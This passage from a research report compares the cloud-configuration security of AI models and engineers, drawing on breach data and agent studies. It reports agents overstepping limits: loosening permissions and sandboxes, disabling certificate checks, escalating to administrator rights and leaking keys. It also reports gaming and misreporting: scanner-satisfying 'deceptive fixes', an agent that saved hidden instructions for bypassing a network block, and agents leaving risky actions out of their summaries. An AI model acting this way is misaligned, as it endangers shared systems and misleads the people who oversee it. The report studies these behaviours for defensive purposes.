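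Many of the organisations that publish or promote these figures also have something to sell. Tenable, which contributed data to Verizon, leads its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) with the 31% for software vulnerabilities, then recommends its own platform for managing them. The Center for Internet Security picked out the 83% from the same report and recommends its own secure configuration guides. Microsoft ends its account with advice on using Defender for Cloud. Cloud providers have a further reason to talk about misconfiguration, because it places the fault with the customer rather than the platform. These interests help explain why the same data can support such different headlines, though they don't make the figures false.

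### How strong a claim the data allow

The data support the claim that misconfiguration is a regular way into cloud systems, but not that it causes most breaches in general. Mandiant's 7%, the lowest of the figures that count intrusions, is still too high to dismiss. The only figures above half cover cloud systems alone and depend on a broad definition.

The data also aren't enough to determine *h*, the chance that a particular weakness leads to a breach, and they don't separate settings made by agents from those made by people. So if agents made ten times as many changes and left ten times as many weaknesses open, nobody could calculate from these reports how many more breaches would follow.

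The evidence can be much stronger for a single breach, because investigators can use logs to follow the intruder from one setting to the next.

### The firewall and the role at Capital One

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, copied data from the US bank Capital One's storage on AWS. The bank said the data concerned about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. In its criminal complaint of July 2019, the FBI reconstructed the method from a file Thompson had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The file contained three commands and a list of more than 700 storage buckets and folders.

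According to the complaint, a misconfigured firewall let commands from outside reach one of the bank's servers and run there. AWS later told Senator Ron Wyden that it believed the attack used *server-side request forgery*, in which an outsider gets a server to send a request for them. Programs on a rented AWS machine can collect temporary credentials from an internal address, the *metadata service*. Outsiders cannot contact this address directly, but they can obtain the credentials through a server that passes on their requests.

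Thompson's first command obtained credentials for a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role". WAF stands for web application firewall, which is meant to block malicious requests to a website. The second command used the role to list the bank's storage buckets, and the third copied the contents of the buckets the role could read. AWS told Wyden that the role's permissions were probably broader than Capital One had intended.

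The firewall passed on the request that gave Thompson the credentials, and the role's permission let those credentials open customer files. The permission was harmless until somebody got past the firewall, much like the broad grant to the reporting service. A count that allows one way in per incident would include the firewall and miss the permission, although the permission extended the breach from one server to the data of about 106 million people. Encryption did not prevent this because, as Capital One explained, Thompson's access also allowed the data to be decrypted.

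Nothing stopped working while this happened. The bank's logs showed the role listing buckets on 22 March, something Capital One told the FBI the role did not normally do. The bank did not learn of the theft until 17 July, 117 days later, when a stranger emailed it about the file on GitHub. In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, fined Capital One $80 million. It faulted the bank's network security controls and handling of alerts, among other things.

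The breach had causes beyond the firewall and the permission. Thompson chose to commit a crime and was convicted by a jury in 2022. Prosecutors showed that Thompson had built a tool to scan AWS accounts for misconfigurations and had taken data from more than 30 organisations. Senators Wyden and Elizabeth Warren partly blamed Amazon, arguing that it had known about this type of attack and left its metadata service open to it. In November 2019 AWS released a version of the service that is harder to exploit in this way. A safer platform might have stopped the attack despite the bank's mistake, but the bank could also have stopped it by changing either setting.

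### How long a weakness can stay open

Companies often leave excessive permissions in place even after someone has found them. One of Verizon's research partners tracked weak passwords and excessive permissions in the cloud accounts of companies' suppliers, and half were still unfixed after almost eight months. Suppliers fixed half of their multi-factor authentication problems, which involve the second proof of identity required at login, in about a month. The median time to fully fix software vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit was 43 days.

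Verizon's explanation is that everyone agrees multi-factor authentication should be on, but deciding which permissions are excessive is almost impossible in the time a business normally allows. The sample is small (354 exposures) and does not separate permissions from passwords. Still, it suggests that the 30 days the earlier model allows for closing a weakness may be too short. If the company in that model, with 0.12 new weaknesses a day, took an average of 240 days to close each one, it would have about 29 open at any time instead of 3.6.

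A misconfiguration can go unnoticed for much longer. In May 2023 Toyota announced that a misconfigured cloud environment had left data on about 2.15 million customers in Japan open to outsiders from November 2013 to April 2023. The data included identification numbers for the vehicles and their in-car devices, and where each vehicle had been and when. Toyota blamed the exposure on not explaining and enforcing its data-handling rules well enough. It said it had found no evidence of misuse, but this is only modest reassurance because after nearly a decade a company may no longer have the logs that would show who accessed the data.

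Toyota customers' connected services worked whether or not the data was private, so the mistake gave customers nothing to complain about. In the model, that one weakness, open for about 3,450 days, adds as much to the average as 115 weaknesses that each last 30 days. The case made the news because it was extreme, but weaknesses that nobody finds are never reported.

After the announcement, Toyota examined its other cloud environments. By the end of the month it had disclosed further exposures, including one that affected about 260,000 customers and dated back to 2015.

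## How securely models write and repair configuration, compared with engineers

The breach reports do not separate settings that people chose from settings that AI models chose, so comparing the two requires collecting configuration from both and judging it by the same standard, as Shaw did in August 2026. The result is evidence about *p*, the share of changes that weaken security, which the multiplier and operator views disagree about.

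### The same scanners for models and people

Shaw's benchmark, GenIaC-SecBench, contains 100 written descriptions of infrastructure to deploy. Sixty involve a single cloud service, such as a storage bucket, and forty involve larger systems that combine networks, identities, data and monitoring. Shaw gave each description to 12 model configurations: nine models from six vendors, plus three variants of two of those models that differ only in how they reason before answering. The standing instructions told each model to act as a senior cloud engineer and write production-ready code, but did not mention security. Each model answered each description in a single request, without tools or feedback.

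This produced 1,196 files. (The other four were too long for the model to finish.) Shaw ran three scanners, Checkov, Trivy and KICS, over all of them. Each scanner compares a file with a list of security rules and reports a *finding* wherever the file breaks one. Shaw then ran the same scanners over 634 human-written files from three public repositories.

Shaw divided the number of findings by the number of resources, because a file that declares fifty resources has more chances to break a rule than one that declares two. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model had the fewest findings of any model, but only because it declared almost nothing that the scanners could read, and its estimated rate per resource was the highest.

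Small files still have more findings per resource than large ones. In the human-written files, the figure fell from 4.51 in files with one resource to 1.10 in files with twenty or more. One likely reason is that Terraform treats many protections, such as a bucket's block on public access, as separate resources, so protecting a bucket adds resources as well as removing findings. An engineer who wrote only large files would look about four times as careful as one with the same habits who wrote only small files. Shaw therefore compared files only with others of similar size.

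| Resources declared in the file | Findings per resource, models relative to people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 times |
| 2 | 2.4 times |
| 3–5 | 2.3 times |
| 6–10 | 1.8 times |
| 11–20 | 2.3 times |
| 20+ | 1.4 times (not statistically significant) |

Models did worse than people in every size group, although the difference for the largest files could be due to chance. In a weighted average over the groups, the 12 configurations had between 3.21 and 3.87 times as many findings per resource as people did. Shaw points out that the gap is widest for the shortest files, which reviewers are least likely to examine closely.

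When Claude Opus 4.6 used *extended thinking*, a mode in which the model works through a problem before it answers, findings per resource on the simple tasks fell by about 13%. That would lower a ratio of 3.5 to about 3.0, which is still far from the human level. The runs with and without extended thinking also used different randomness settings, which may account for part of the drop. Prompting the same model to think step by step made no measurable difference. Even with extended thinking, the model reasoned very little on simple tasks, typically spending 29 tokens (word fragments) on reasoning and 886 on the whole answer, so the experiment is weak evidence of what longer reasoning could achieve.

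If the ratio of 3.5 applied to *p*, the 2% in the earlier model would become 7%, and a company making 200 changes a day would have an average of 126 open weaknesses instead of 36. There are several reasons to doubt that the ratio applies exactly.

### Why the ratio is hard to interpret

Of the 100 descriptions, 52 specified something insecure, such as a server with an open port for remote login. A model that opens the port has followed its instructions, but the scanners still flag it. Another 33 descriptions required a protection, such as a private bucket. Only 15 described what the system should do and left security to the model. These are the closest to the work of an operations agent trying to get a service running again.

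The gap remains when Shaw leaves out the 52 insecure requests. Every model configuration still had at least 2.4 times as many findings per resource as people did. The 15 purely functional descriptions had a ratio of 4.01, but they yielded only 149 usable files across all 12 model configurations. An independent researcher who audited Shaw's published data sorted the descriptions by different rules, counted ten as purely functional and got a ratio of 2.50. The two classifications agreed on only 75 of the 100 descriptions. Both ratios are well above 1, but Shaw concludes that the subset is too small, and too sensitive to how the descriptions are sorted, to show what models do by default. The first version of Shaw's paper wrongly described all the prompts as purely functional, an error the audit found.

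The human-written files are also a weak baseline. The people who wrote them were not working from the same descriptions, and many of the files are examples for others to learn from, not configuration that a company runs. An example might omit protections to stay short, or include more than usual to show good practice. Shaw does not claim to know which effect is stronger. The files come from three repositories, so they may also reflect the habits of a fairly small group of maintainers.

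Another difficulty is that, as Shaw warns, the resource counts for two formats are too low, which makes the findings per resource look too high. Generated files averaged only 0.90 counted resources in CloudFormation, AWS's own configuration format, and 1.15 in Kubernetes. The two formats make up 240 of the generated files, a fifth of the total. Shaw matched files by size but not by format, so many of the 240 may have ended up among the single-resource files and exaggerated the ratio of 4.9.

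The count is most reliable for Terraform, where models had 4.60 findings per resource and people had 2.75, a ratio of about 1.7. This comparison probably understates the gap because it ignores size, and the models' files were about ten times as large as the human ones. It still suggests that the gap is more than a counting error.

A finding also isn't proof of an exploitable hole. Trivy and KICS grade findings by severity, and they rated about 18% of those in the generated files high or critical. Shaw gives no such breakdown for the human files, so the extra findings could be mostly trivial or mostly serious. The totals combine the reports of all three scanners, which differ in how much they flag, so a single weakness can count up to three times.

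Finally, most of the generated files would not have deployed. Even the strongest models wrote files that passed the format's validity checks only 27% to 35% of the time. Terraform would reject an invalid file, and a real agent would read the error and try again. Shaw's data don't show whether the weaknesses would remain after that revision.

Together, the results make it likely that these models wrote less secure configuration than the people in the sample, but the size of the difference is quite uncertain.

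### Requests that invite a weak setting

Operations agents often work from hurried requests, which may themselves contain a security weakness. Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026), in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 89 such requests, which they derived from weak patterns in real GitHub scripts for Ansible and Puppet, two tools that configure servers. A request might ask the model to protect passwords with SHA1 without mentioning that the algorithm is outdated.

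GPT-4o and Gemini each produced a fully secure script for only 7% of the requests. GPT-4o wrote a weak script without a warning in 75% of cases, and Gemini did so in 56%. When the prompt explicitly asked for secure code, those shares fell to 44% and 34%, but fewer than one script in five was fully secure.

The researchers designed every request to lead towards a weakness, so the 93% figure does not apply to everything these models write. Engineers did not receive the same requests, and an engineer whose manager asked for SHA1 might also have used it. Earlier studies found at least one weakness in roughly 18% to 33% of ordinary scripts written by people, but those studies did not select scripts for tasks that invite mistakes. In the tests, the models often carried out an unsafe instruction without comment, which matters for the temporary exceptions that Jha et al. describe, where the developer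 may be counting on someone to object.

Asking models to check for weaknesses produced uneven results. When given real scripts from GitHub and a general request for a security review, GPT-4o found weaknesses in 42% of the scripts that had them and Gemini in 51%. Step-by-step instructions raised both rates considerably but made the models worse at noticing excessive privileges. Of the nine scripts that gave administrator rights by default, GPT-4o identified three with the detailed instructions, down from four, and Gemini identified four, down from eight. Nine scripts are too few to establish a rate, but excessive privilege is the weakness at issue in the storage example, and it was one of the hardest for these models to spot.

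Further training can greatly improve how well models recognize security weaknesses. *GENSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2023 on nine kinds of weakness in 148 hand-checked scripts. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses weaknesses or raises false alarms. GPT-4 scored at most 0.592, and the best version of CodeLlama, a smaller model for writing code, scored 0.303. After training on a dataset about such weaknesses, CodeLlama reached 0.858, and the scripts it wrote also worked more often. Developers can therefore reduce a model's tendency to overlook weaknesses, at least for the kinds they know to train for.

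The most direct evidence on permissions comes from *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025). The researchers asked GPT-4 to write AWS permission policies and compared each one with a reference policy. They translated both policies into logical formulas and used a *solver*, a program that searches for a case meeting stated conditions, to find requests that one policy allows and the other refuses. If the solver finds a request that only GPT-4's policy allows, and none that only the reference allows, GPT-4's policy is strictly broader.

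The method distinguishes between the two repairs to the reporting service, which the health check could not do. The solver would show that the broad grant is strictly more permissive than the other repair, and it could produce an example of a request that only the broad grant allows, such as deleting a backup.

When Vatsa and colleagues described the access they wanted in ordinary language, most of GPT-4's 47 policies allowed some requests that the reference policy refused, and refused some that the reference allowed. The researchers inspected the policies, judged them too broad, and blamed the imprecise descriptions. Structured requests that named the user, the action and the resource produced precise policies in most cases. An alert that a sales report cannot read its files is closer to an imprecise description, and an agent has to work out the user, the action and the resource for itself.

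In another of their tests, GPT-4 received lists of requests to allow or refuse, and its policies handled 83.82% of the requests correctly on average. The lists contained 30 to 150 requests to allow but only 5 to 20 to refuse. On a list with 90 to allow and 12 to refuse, a policy that allowed everything would score 88%. A test made up mostly of requests that should succeed rewards broad access, as the reporting service's health check did. The reference policies are also an imperfect standard, since 40 of the 47 came from AWS forum users who were asking for help with them.

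### How much access engineers grant

Engineers also grant far more access than their programs need. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, examined 789 *serverless* applications from public GitHub repositories. The developers of these applications supply short programs called functions, and AWS runs the machines. The researchers' tool, PrivLess, lists every call an application's code makes to AWS, looks up the permissions those calls require and compares them with the permissions the developers granted.

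Almost half of the applications (47.7%) had permissions they did not need. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. On average, applications had 683 permissions and needed 2.4, but a few wildcards, each of which can stand for hundreds of permissions, raise the average number held.

In 114 of the applications, about one in seven, the developers did something very like the broad repair and allowed every action in some AWS service on every resource. Seven applications went further and allowed every action in every service. The researchers found permissions that could help an attacker gain greater powers in 93 applications, of which 19 needed them. Twelve applications had permission to interfere with defences, for instance by turning off logging or deleting alarms, and none needed it.

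PrivLess may overstate the excess, because it misses calls that an application makes through some third-party libraries or directly over the web. The researchers checked the results by trying the reduced permissions on five applications. One would not deploy, and in the other four they found one function that the reduction had broken. It is also unclear how many of the applications in the full study are in serious commercial use. The researchers collected the code in October 2025, so AI assistants may have written some of it.

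This is good evidence for part of the operator view. An agent that responds to an access error by granting `s3:*` is doing what many developers already do. But the study does not show that agents and developers do it equally often. Testing that would require running a tool like PrivLess on applications that agents and people had written for the same purposes.

The study also shows that scanner-based comparisons such as Shaw's can miss excessive permissions. The developers of one task-management application gave all five of its functions the same six database permissions, although each function needed only one. Because the policy lists the permissions by name, a rule against wildcards would not flag it, even though an attacker who took over the function that lists tasks could also delete tasks.

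### Whether repairs remove more than they add

The repair view holds only if models remove more weaknesses than they introduce. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) measured both. Chauhan, who had also audited Shaw's data, took 50 Terraform files and 20 Kubernetes files, each breaking at least one rule, from the examples that Checkov's developers use to test their scanner. Three models tried to repair every file under three procedures, for a total of 630 runs. Chauhan counted a repair as verified if Checkov could still read the file, the targeted finding was gone and no new kind of finding had appeared.

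One Terraform file defined servers with unencrypted disks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the disks unencrypted and instead changed a setting so that the servers would no longer have public internet addresses. A reviewer could easily have taken this for a sensible improvement, but it would have cut off any customers who relied on those addresses. Checkov still reported the missing encryption, and Chauhan's program passed the report back to the model, which added the encryption on its second attempt.

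Feedback of this kind made a large difference. With a single attempt, the models produced verified repairs for 32% to 50% of the Terraform files. With up to two retries, the rate rose to 68% for Sonnet, 70% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kubernetes files were easier to repair, and both Claude models repaired all 20 under every procedure.

Across the three models, the procedure with retries removed the targeted finding in 121 of 150 Terraform runs and introduced a new kind of finding in 8. Some results without retries were worse. When Maverick had one attempt and only a general instruction to fix the file, it introduced new kinds of findings in 9 of the 20 Kubernetes files.

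The models also repaired some weaknesses more reliably than others. With retries, they repaired 97% of the Terraform files that lacked encryption, often by adding a single line, but only 71% of those that gave too much access. To narrow a permission correctly, a model needs information about what the program uses, which the file may not contain.

Chauhan's test could have missed some new weaknesses. It counts a finding as new only if the original file did not already break the same rule, so it would miss a second open port in a file that already had one. The test also used Checkov to both guide and grade the repairs. A model can satisfy a scanner without removing the danger, and the test would record this as a success.

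In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) gave three models one attempt each at repairing 68 real Terraform modules (reusable sets of configuration files) and 28 modules with a planted defect. For their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the targeted finding disappeared in 83.3% of cases. The researchers then generated a Terraform plan from each repaired module, compared it with the plan for the original and judged the difference by hand.

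Only 14 of the 68 real modules reached this comparison. The others often dropped out because the test environment lacked something they needed. In 10 of the 14, the weakness was still there. Across the three models, the share ranged from 57% to 71%. The researchers call such a repair a *deceptive fix*, a term that describes the edit's effect, not the model's intentions. In their main example, a model rearranges a permission policy so that the scanner's rule against wildcards no longer applies, but the wildcard remains. Fourteen modules are too few to give a reliable rate, and modules that are easy to test may differ from the rest. They are still enough to show that the 83.3% should not be read as a rate of successful repair.

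The same doubt applies to *LLMSecConfig* (Ye, Le and Babar, 2025), a widely cited study that used a model to repair 1,000 real Kubernetes configurations. *LLMSecConfig* reported a success rate of 94.3%, compared with 40.2% for a GPT-4o-mini baseline, and a rate of 0.024 for newly introduced errors. The system gives the model the scanner's report, the documentation for the broken rule and the rule's source code. It then reruns the scanner and lets the model try again until no findings remain or the attempts run out.

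Seeing a check's source code helps the model make the right edit, but it also shows the model exactly what will satisfy the check. The researchers give the example of a Kubernetes setting that, when `false`, stops a program from gaining extra privileges. The rule they print passes any file with that value, but they explain that Kubernetes ignores the setting if the program also has a powerful capability called `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. A model could change the setting, pass the rule and leave the program as powerful as before, unless a separate rule caught the capability. The validation they describe also does not run the repaired application to see whether it still works.

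### Repairs that draw on the running system

A configuration file shows which permissions a program has, but often not which ones it uses. Logs can supply the missing information. *KubeGuard* (Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues, 2025) gave models a summary of what each program in a Kubernetes cluster had done, along with its configuration files, and asked for a more restrictive configuration. The logs recorded requests to the control plane, network traffic and activity inside the programs.

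The researchers tested this by adding unneeded permissions to two demonstration applications, an online boutique and a pet-supply shop. When trimming roles, GPT-4o made no wrong suggestions and caught 91.4% of what it should have removed. Most of the permissions it missed were in supporting services such as databases, where nothing in the logs justified keeping them. For network rules, it caught 94%, and 99% of its suggestions were correct.

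These results are better than those the models achieved on excessive access from files alone, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The researchers had planted many of the excess permissions and used an automatic generator to simulate customer traffic. In a real company, a program may need a permission only once a year, to close the accounts or restore a backup. Logs from an ordinary month would not include its use, and an agent that removed the permission would cause a failure long after people had forgotten the change. KubeGuard only recommends changes, so an operator who knows about the yearly task can reject the removal.

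Another precaution is to test a repair before applying it to production. Shahriar and colleagues describe a system that tries repairs in an isolated replica of the company's cloud environment and then applies the verified steps to production, but they give no success rate for it. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) proposes a similar control for agents that repair faults. The control simulates how a proposed repair would affect the services that depend on the broken one and estimates how confidently operators could undo the repair. If that confidence is too low, a person decides.

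A rehearsal would probably have exposed the change that removed the servers' public addresses, if the replica received realistic customer traffic. It would not have caught the broad storage grant, because the report builds correctly in a replica too. To catch that, the rehearsal has to include requests that should fail. Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested their reduced permissions this way, calling AWS actions they had removed from each policy and confirming that AWS refused them. An operator could do the same after any permissions repair, for instance by checking that the reporting service cannot open the payroll bucket.

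### What a fair comparison would need

None of the measured results above comes from an agent repairing a live production system. In most of the studies a model wrote or edited a file, and in KubeGuard it made recommendations. Shaw's study comes closest to comparing models with people, but the people had different tasks. Vendors have replaced many of the tested models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so current agents may have a lower *p* than these studies suggest.

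A better experiment would give engineers and agents the same broken systems, permissions and tools. A third group should be engineers working with an AI assistant, since many already do. The instructions should state only which service has to work again. If they mention security, as more than half of Shaw's prompts did, the experiment measures how well participants follow instructions.

Researchers would then compare the running system before and after each repair. For permissions, they could use Vatsa and colleagues' method to list the requests that AWS had previously refused but would now allow, and the reverse. They would also need to test the services that depend on the repaired one. *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (2026) tests whether a live map of which services call each other helps a model write correct patches. Researchers could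 use such a map to identify repairs that close a hole by breaking another team's service.

Experts disagree about what counts as a security problem, so several people should judge severity, without knowing whether an engineer or an agent made each change. The experiment should run for weeks so that it can record whether somebody reverses a temporary exception. The results should give weaknesses per day as well as per change, since agents may make many more changes than engineers.

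With those measurements, a company could work out how many repairs to attempt each day to keep the number of open weaknesses level. If ordinary changes add *N* weaknesses a day, and each attempted repair removes an average of *s* weaknesses and adds an average of *a*, the company would need to attempt *N* / (*s* − *a*) repairs a day.

In the earlier model, a company making 200 changes a day let 1.2 new weaknesses a day into production. Chauhan's Terraform runs with retries put *s* at about 0.81 and *a* at 0.05 or more, so the company would need about 1.6 attempted repairs a day to offset them. If 71% of the apparent successes left the weakness in place, as in the worst of Alsaid and colleagues' results, *s* would fall to about 0.23 and the company would need nearly seven attempts a day. Both sets of figures come from small samples, and the calculation treats all weaknesses as equally serious.

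In Chauhan's tests, a verified repair cost less than five US cents, and the slowest model averaged under 18 seconds per file. But every repair began with a scanner finding. A scanner might never flag the task-management application's six permissions, which are each listed by name, and then no agent would be assigned to remove them.

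## Whether agents weaken safeguards to finish a task

In most of the tests described so far, a model could only propose an insecure setting. An agent with command-line access can apply one, and a study of Harvard University's research computing cluster found agents doing so. Zheng and colleagues monitored the cluster from July 7 to August 1, 2026, while 1,611 people ran scientific programs on more than 1,740 machines. About a fifth of the users they observed ran coding agents, which write programs and execute commands on a user's behalf.

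### What agents did on a shared cluster

An agent on the cluster works through its user's account, so the account name does not show whether a person or an agent issued a command. The researchers instead traced each command back through the chain of programs that had started it. They labelled the command as agent-driven if the chain led back to the software of a known agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, and as human-driven if it led back to a terminal session with no agent in the chain. They left out everything else.

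This method identifies the program that launched a command but not who decided to run it. If a researcher told an agent to make a folder public, the command would still count as the agent's. The monitor also checked only five times a second, so it could miss commands that start and finish between checks, as file permission changes usually do.

By this measure, agents issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute and people 0.17, which gives the ratio of 20.8 mentioned earlier. Some of the agents' commands removed protections. Agents ran `chmod 777`, which lets every user of a machine read, change and run a file. They switched off certificate checks, told a package installer to trust a source without verifying it, and retried failed commands with administrator rights. Some loosened the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain them. One agent started a server that exposed the cluster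 to the public internet without a password.

Zheng and colleagues think agents weaken safeguards because they prioritize completing the task and treat errors as obstacles. If an agent lets everyone change a file, the file still works for its owner, so the user who asked for the task has no reason to notice. The change might not matter much on a personal laptop, but on a shared cluster it could let a stranger alter someone's research data.

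Over three weeks, the researchers also found 127 exposed API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services. A key included in a command can leak because other users of the same machine may be able to see running commands. Agents can spread the leak by copying a command's output into files and logs. But people also type keys into commands, and the study does not separate the keys exposed by agents from those exposed by people.

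It gives no count of the weakened permissions and certificate checks, and doesn't compare them with how often people did the same. It does count destructive commands. For example, 235 users' agents ran `rm -f`, which deletes files without asking for confirmation, 23,655 times, or about 101 times per user. People typing for themselves ran it about 18 times per user. Agents issue many more commands of every kind, so this ratio of 5.6 doesn't show that a typical agent command is more dangerous than a typical human one.

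The people who used agents may also have differed from those who did not, for instance by doing more programming. The agents belonged to researchers and worked on experiments with an ordinary user's permissions. An administrator's agent might have clearer instructions about security, but weakening safeguards would do more damage with an administrator's access. The study shows that agents do weaken safeguards on a live system, but not how often they do so or whether engineers do it less.

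### How often an error leads to a weaker setting

The best source for how often agents weaken safeguards to finish a task is *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), a controlled experiment at Cornell University. The researchers gave agents seven simple tasks, such as summarising a file or fetching data from a website, and made each task run into an ordinary error. The file might be missing, the agent might lack permission to read it, or the website might temporarily refuse further requests. Nobody attacked the agents or tried to mislead them.

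In 64.9% of the 2,000 runs with an error, the agent planned, tried or carried out at least one action that the researchers classed as unsafe and of medium or high severity. Many of these actions had little to do with configuration, such as searching through unrelated files or emailing strangers to ask for the missing data. A smaller subset most closely resembles the Harvard observations, and the researchers break it down for 912 runs of one model, GPT-5, in four agent systems.

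In those runs, the agent changed access controls, or planned to, in 13 cases. All 13 came from the 144 runs in which permissions blocked the agent (about 9%), and one agent system, Magentic-One, accounted for 10 of them. Agents also weakened transport security, the encryption and certificate checks that protect a connection, in 95 cases. All 95 came from web tasks, including 24 from the 72 runs in which the website was limiting requests. How likely an agent is to weaken a setting therefore depends heavily on which error it encounters and on the software around the model.

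The errors seem to cause the unsafe actions. When the researchers applied the same classification to 406 successful runs without an error, they found only three unsafe actions, two of them low in severity. A language model did most of the classifying, but in a sample, human experts agreed with its choice of category 96.5% of the time.

In one run, an agent could not read a file it had been asked for. It searched the machine, found a log of administrator commands and discovered that it could use administrator rights, which the researchers had left available without a password. It then printed all its environment settings, which included the secret value in the file and the researchers' own OpenAI key, and returned the secret without opening the file. The run supports the operator view to some extent, since an agent without administrator rights could not have finished the task that way.

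Another run shows that the surrounding software can push an agent past a sensible stopping point. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, had to analyse a data file that did not exist. It traced the failure to what looked like a network block, stopped and wrote down what it had found. But the researchers had switched on a mode that restarts the agent until it reaches its goal. After the restart, the agent got around the block, saved instructions for doing so where later sessions would read them, and kept looking for the file. Its final answer mentioned the workaround but not the saved instructions.

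Operations agents often run in a similar loop. In Li and colleagues' system, for example, a model keeps working until no detector is firing. If an agent in such a loop lacks the access it needs for a secure repair, the service stays broken until a person steps in or the agent finds an insecure repair.

Across all the models, agents left out 41% of their successful medium- and high-severity actions from their final messages to the user. The omissions may not be deliberate, since a summary of a long task has to leave something out. But an engineer who reads only the summary would miss many of the changes, even where a full record of commands exists.

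### When the instruction is vague

An agent can also go too far without meeting any error, because its instructions are incomplete. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 kinds of task from software development and operations. Each is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool. Typical tasks are deleting an old branch of code, rolling back a release and silencing an alert.

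The researchers wrote 32 versions of each instruction, 2,208 in all, while keeping the system and the correct action the same. The versions differ in how clearly they state the intended action and how specifically they identify the target, which may have a full name or only a description such as "the old one". Each of these varies over four levels. The versions also place the work on either a contained system or a shared production system, where a mistake would do more damage.

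After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state and recorded whether the agent had changed the intended object, changed the wrong one, or done more than the task required. The last category includes using an unnecessarily broad command on the right object, so this method could catch a change like the broad storage grant.

Agents crossed at least one of these boundaries in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and agent software. The paper's abstract gives this range as a share of runs, without mentioning that it excludes the many runs in which the agent did nothing. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

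The first figure resembles *p* in the earlier model, because it describes the quality of the changes an agent makes. The second also depends on how often the agent acts. DeepSeek-v4 was among the least likely to cross a boundary when it acted, at about 56%, but it crossed one in the highest share of all runs because it acted in 83% of them. Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex software was the most likely to cross a boundary when it acted, but it acted in less than half of its runs.

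The next table shows how the results changed from the clearest version of an instruction to the vaguest, or from the contained system to the shared one.

| What changed in the instruction | Runs in which the agent acted | Of those, fully correct | Of those, went too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action, clear to vague | 72.3% to 58.5% | 50.9% to 29.4% | 47.3% to 66.3% |
| Target, named to vague | 70.9% to 59.5% | 67.9% to 8.6% | 31.4% to 87.0% |
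| Possible damage, small to large | 65.5% to 64.0% | 42.4% to 43.0% | 54.9% to 54.3% |

Vague targets led to the most harm. When the target was vague, agents usually picked a plausible object from what they could see and changed it. The possible scale of the damage made almost no difference to whether they acted or how well they did so. An experienced engineer would normally take more care with a production system than with a test system, though the researchers did not give the tasks to engineers.

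Even a person couldn't reliably follow the vaguest instructions correctly. If three files fit the description "the old one", an engineer who guessed would usually be wrong, so the safe response is to ask. Claude Haiku 4.5 ended 44.5% of its runs in Claude Code with a question, while DeepSeek-v4 did so in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing a tool for it, so a company may be able to reduce guessing without changing the model.

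Agents did worst on the tasks closest to infrastructure operations. They went too far in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% of runs on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, compared with at most 37.6% in each of the other seven categories. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a routing rule or an alert setting can affect everything that shares it, while deleting a branch affects one object.

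The monitoring tasks include silencing a known alert on a development system and reducing how long a system keeps its debugging logs. An agent that goes too far on these tasks could silence alerts or discard logs that somebody needs, and no outage would follow. However, the 77.2% comes from very few tasks. The paper lists seven in this category but mentions only three when discussing its limitations.

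Two of the three models, Haiku and Codex-5.1-mini, are their developers' smaller ones, and more capable models may do better. The agents also ran without confirmation prompts, on simplified copies of real systems, so the results show what these agents try to do when nobody checks. Companies that allow autonomous operation should take the results seriously, but they don't measure how often a supervised agent would cause damage.

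### Tests that stop at recovery

UnderSpecBench is unusual in checking whether an agent changed things it should have left alone. Benchmarks for operations agents mostly measure whether the agent restores the service. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 90 problems on live Kubernetes systems, with faults in the hardware, operating system, cluster and applications. It counts a repair as successful if the fault is gone and the system is healthy again, judged by signs such as the share of user requests that succeed. The paper describes no check on whether the repair widened access or switched off a protection.

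By that standard, the agents repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of the problems. Even when an agent had misidentified the cause, it restored the system 22% to 62% of the time. Sometimes it recognised a symptom and applied a remedy that usually works, and sometimes it tried remedies until one worked.

Repeated attempts matter for security because each one may change a live system. Stratus, an agent built for operations work, averaged 3.82 attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.6 after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. Stratus can undo a failed attempt, but an agent without that ability has to reverse each failed change itself, and the low cleanup scores in InfraBench suggest that agents often neglect this. If such an agent opened a firewall on its second attempt, the firewall could stay open after its fourth attempt fixed the real fault.

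Clark and colleagues guarded against agents passing by clearing an alert without removing the defect. They report that in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, an agent could pass 8 of 18 repair problems this way by repeatedly restarting programs. Their own checks examine the live system instead of the alerts, which makes it harder to pass without fixing the fault, but an insecure repair that fixes the fault still passes.

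SRE-Marathon, the benchmark that supplied the list of agent tools in the first part, adds an explicit penalty for dangerous actions. Tian and colleagues introduced about sixty faults in an hour, many of them overlapping, and scored each agent on three steps for every fault. Let *a* be 1 if the agent linked the right alerts to the fault and 0 if not. Let *b* be 1 if it identified the cause, and *c* be 1 if it repaired the fault in time. Then *d* is 1 if the agent attempted any forbidden operation during the whole run. The score is

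100 × (1 − d/2) × the average over all faults of (a + ab + abc)/3

An agent gets a third of the credit for a fault when it links the alerts, another third when it also finds the cause, and the last third when it also makes the repair. The score multiplies the terms for these steps, so a lucky repair after a wrong diagnosis earns nothing extra. A single forbidden operation halves the score for the run.

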